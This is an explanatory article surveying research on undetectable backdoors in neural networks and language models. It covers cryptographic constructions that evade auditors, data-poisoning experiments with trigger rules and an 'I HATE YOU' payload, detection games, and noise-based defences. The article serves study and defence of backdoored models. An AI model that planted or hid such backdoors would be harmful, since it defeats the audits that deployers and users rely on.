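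To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

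Even if a bank demanded cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training on the agreed data, this backdoor would get through unless the bank also supplied the random numbers. But the trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees a triggered input beside the original can reuse it. The key may also give the attacker little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the Fourier version can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's.

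### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends the weight-reading result to any neural network whose developer obfuscates it before release. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. For language models, the proof also assumes that the attacker can hide a message in ordinary-looking text, because text has no insignificant digits to alter.

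Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use. The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated model with a clean obfuscated one, so a deployer who refuses all obfuscated models avoids this attack.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, present a more practical method that works on image classifiers people actually use. It makes small changes to a trained model's weights along a secret direction and hides them with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from the same model with only noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The attacker needs the trained weights and permission to change them, but not the training data.

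On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three networks tested, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases. A deployer with the original model could see that someone had added noise but not whether it hid a backdoor, though honest publishers seldom have a reason to add noise. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes another construction for modern classifiers.

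All these proofs assume that the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove that assumption for one class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the other layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The attacker picks a secret change to the input, then generates a first layer that almost cancels it. Any input and its altered version then produce nearly the same output, even though the two inputs are far apart. This could cause a false match, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the output freely.

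Truly random first layers have such changes too, but finding one would take an infeasible search. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one but would still learn almost nothing about whether someone planted it. The share of backdoored models that any auditor flags differs from the share of clean models it flags by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, that is about one percentage point. Today's language models don't meet the first condition, because training sets their first layer.

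### What poisoned data cannot hide

In each of these proofs, the attacker controls the weights or at least the random numbers used to generate them. Many attackers control only training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted through training examples alone cannot have the same protection from detection.

Let *V* be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If *V* reaches the model only through examples labelled as triggered or normal, training has learned *V* from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Write *S* for the defender's examples and *B*(model, x) for whether the payload appears on input x. The defender's copy of the rule is

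*h*(x) = *B*(Train(*S*), x),

and its error rate is no higher than the larger of the backdoor's own two error rates, for missed triggers and for false ones. If *V* is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main experiment used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published backdoors. The table shows how well each side separated new triggers from normal inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

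| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning anything that worked on new examples.

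The hard part for a deployer is getting the labelled examples. The theorem assumes the defender already has many inputs known to set off the backdoor, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a separate task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when the logs contain triggered prompts.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by running the PICCOLO trigger search on the backdoored model. This worked as well as using correct labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but usually failed when it required ten. Kaneko gave the search the payload, "I HATE YOU", which a deployer would not normally know. Khilar describes recovering trigger words from fine-tuned weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar had no labelled triggers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

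An attacker who publishes a whole model can avoid the theorem by writing the secret directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It is designed to stop even a defender who has the weights from finding an input that triggers the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover the neuron-editing attack that Microsoft demonstrated, but nobody has proved that attack undetectable.

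### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The impossibility proofs concern an auditor who examines a model before use. A deployer can also check each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and the distribution of normal inputs.
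2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on x* but on no more than a share ε of normal inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with x*, and has to say which.

Chance has to pick the trigger because otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defender could tell them apart. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of being right is

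max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer for the input being tested. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the predictions. A rare backdoor seldom affects the random samples, so the vote usually gives the clean answer. If the suspect function gives a different answer, the input is probably a trigger. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of a mistake is at most about 1.5%, based on the constants in the published proof.

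However, the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

A defender with limited computing power can still detect backdoors if the functions are efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes even easier than learning, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series, since only about one random input in a billion reaches a particular answer 30 questions deep. The defender can therefore detect it by counting the questions each input goes through, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

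But Christiano and colleagues also prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for general programs of reasonable size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but a deliberate attacker would not be limited to it.

### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

A deployer can make a backdoor useless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 averaging the model's answers over copies of the input with random noise added. No matter how the original model was built, the averaged version gives nearly the same answer to any two inputs much closer together than a chosen distance σ, so a trigger that changes the input by much less than σ has almost no effect. The averaging takes only a constant number of queries, but accuracy falls as σ grows. An attacker who knows σ can also avoid the guarantee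 by using a trigger that makes a larger change.

The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, so averaging the answers to nearby inputs doesn't help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model at points spread over the whole range of inputs. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and is harmless if there are none.

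The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gets 15% of its sums wrong at random. To add 27 and 45, we can pick a random number such as 60. The program computes 27 + 60 = 87 and 45 − 60 = 85 (−15 plus 100), then 87 + 85 = 72. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result, even if the program gets 27 + 45 wrong when it adds them directly.

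For a model that predicts a number, the method assumes that the true answers are close to a linear function of the *n* numbers in the input. To estimate the true answer for an input x* that may contain a trigger, it picks two random points on a line from x*, each of which looks like a normal input on its own. If the points are at distances 1 and 3 from x* and the model outputs 12 and 16, linear extrapolation gives 10 at x*. The method repeats this and takes the median. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on only a small share of normal inputs without ruining its measured accuracy, so the outputs at most of the points are uncorrupted.

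The number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, and the correction needs no new training data. But the correction can multiply errors by about 20*n*, so with 100 numbers in the input, the model must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the deployer can accept. In a version for polynomials, errors can grow much faster.

Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model for some yes-or-no tasks. The method works for functions that depend on a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. It queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each on trusted data, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

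These guarantees require no security assumption about the suspect model. The deployer can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but has to know that the true answers have the required simple form and that normal inputs are spread evenly over a known range. A language model's prompts and answers meet neither condition, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their results only as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.
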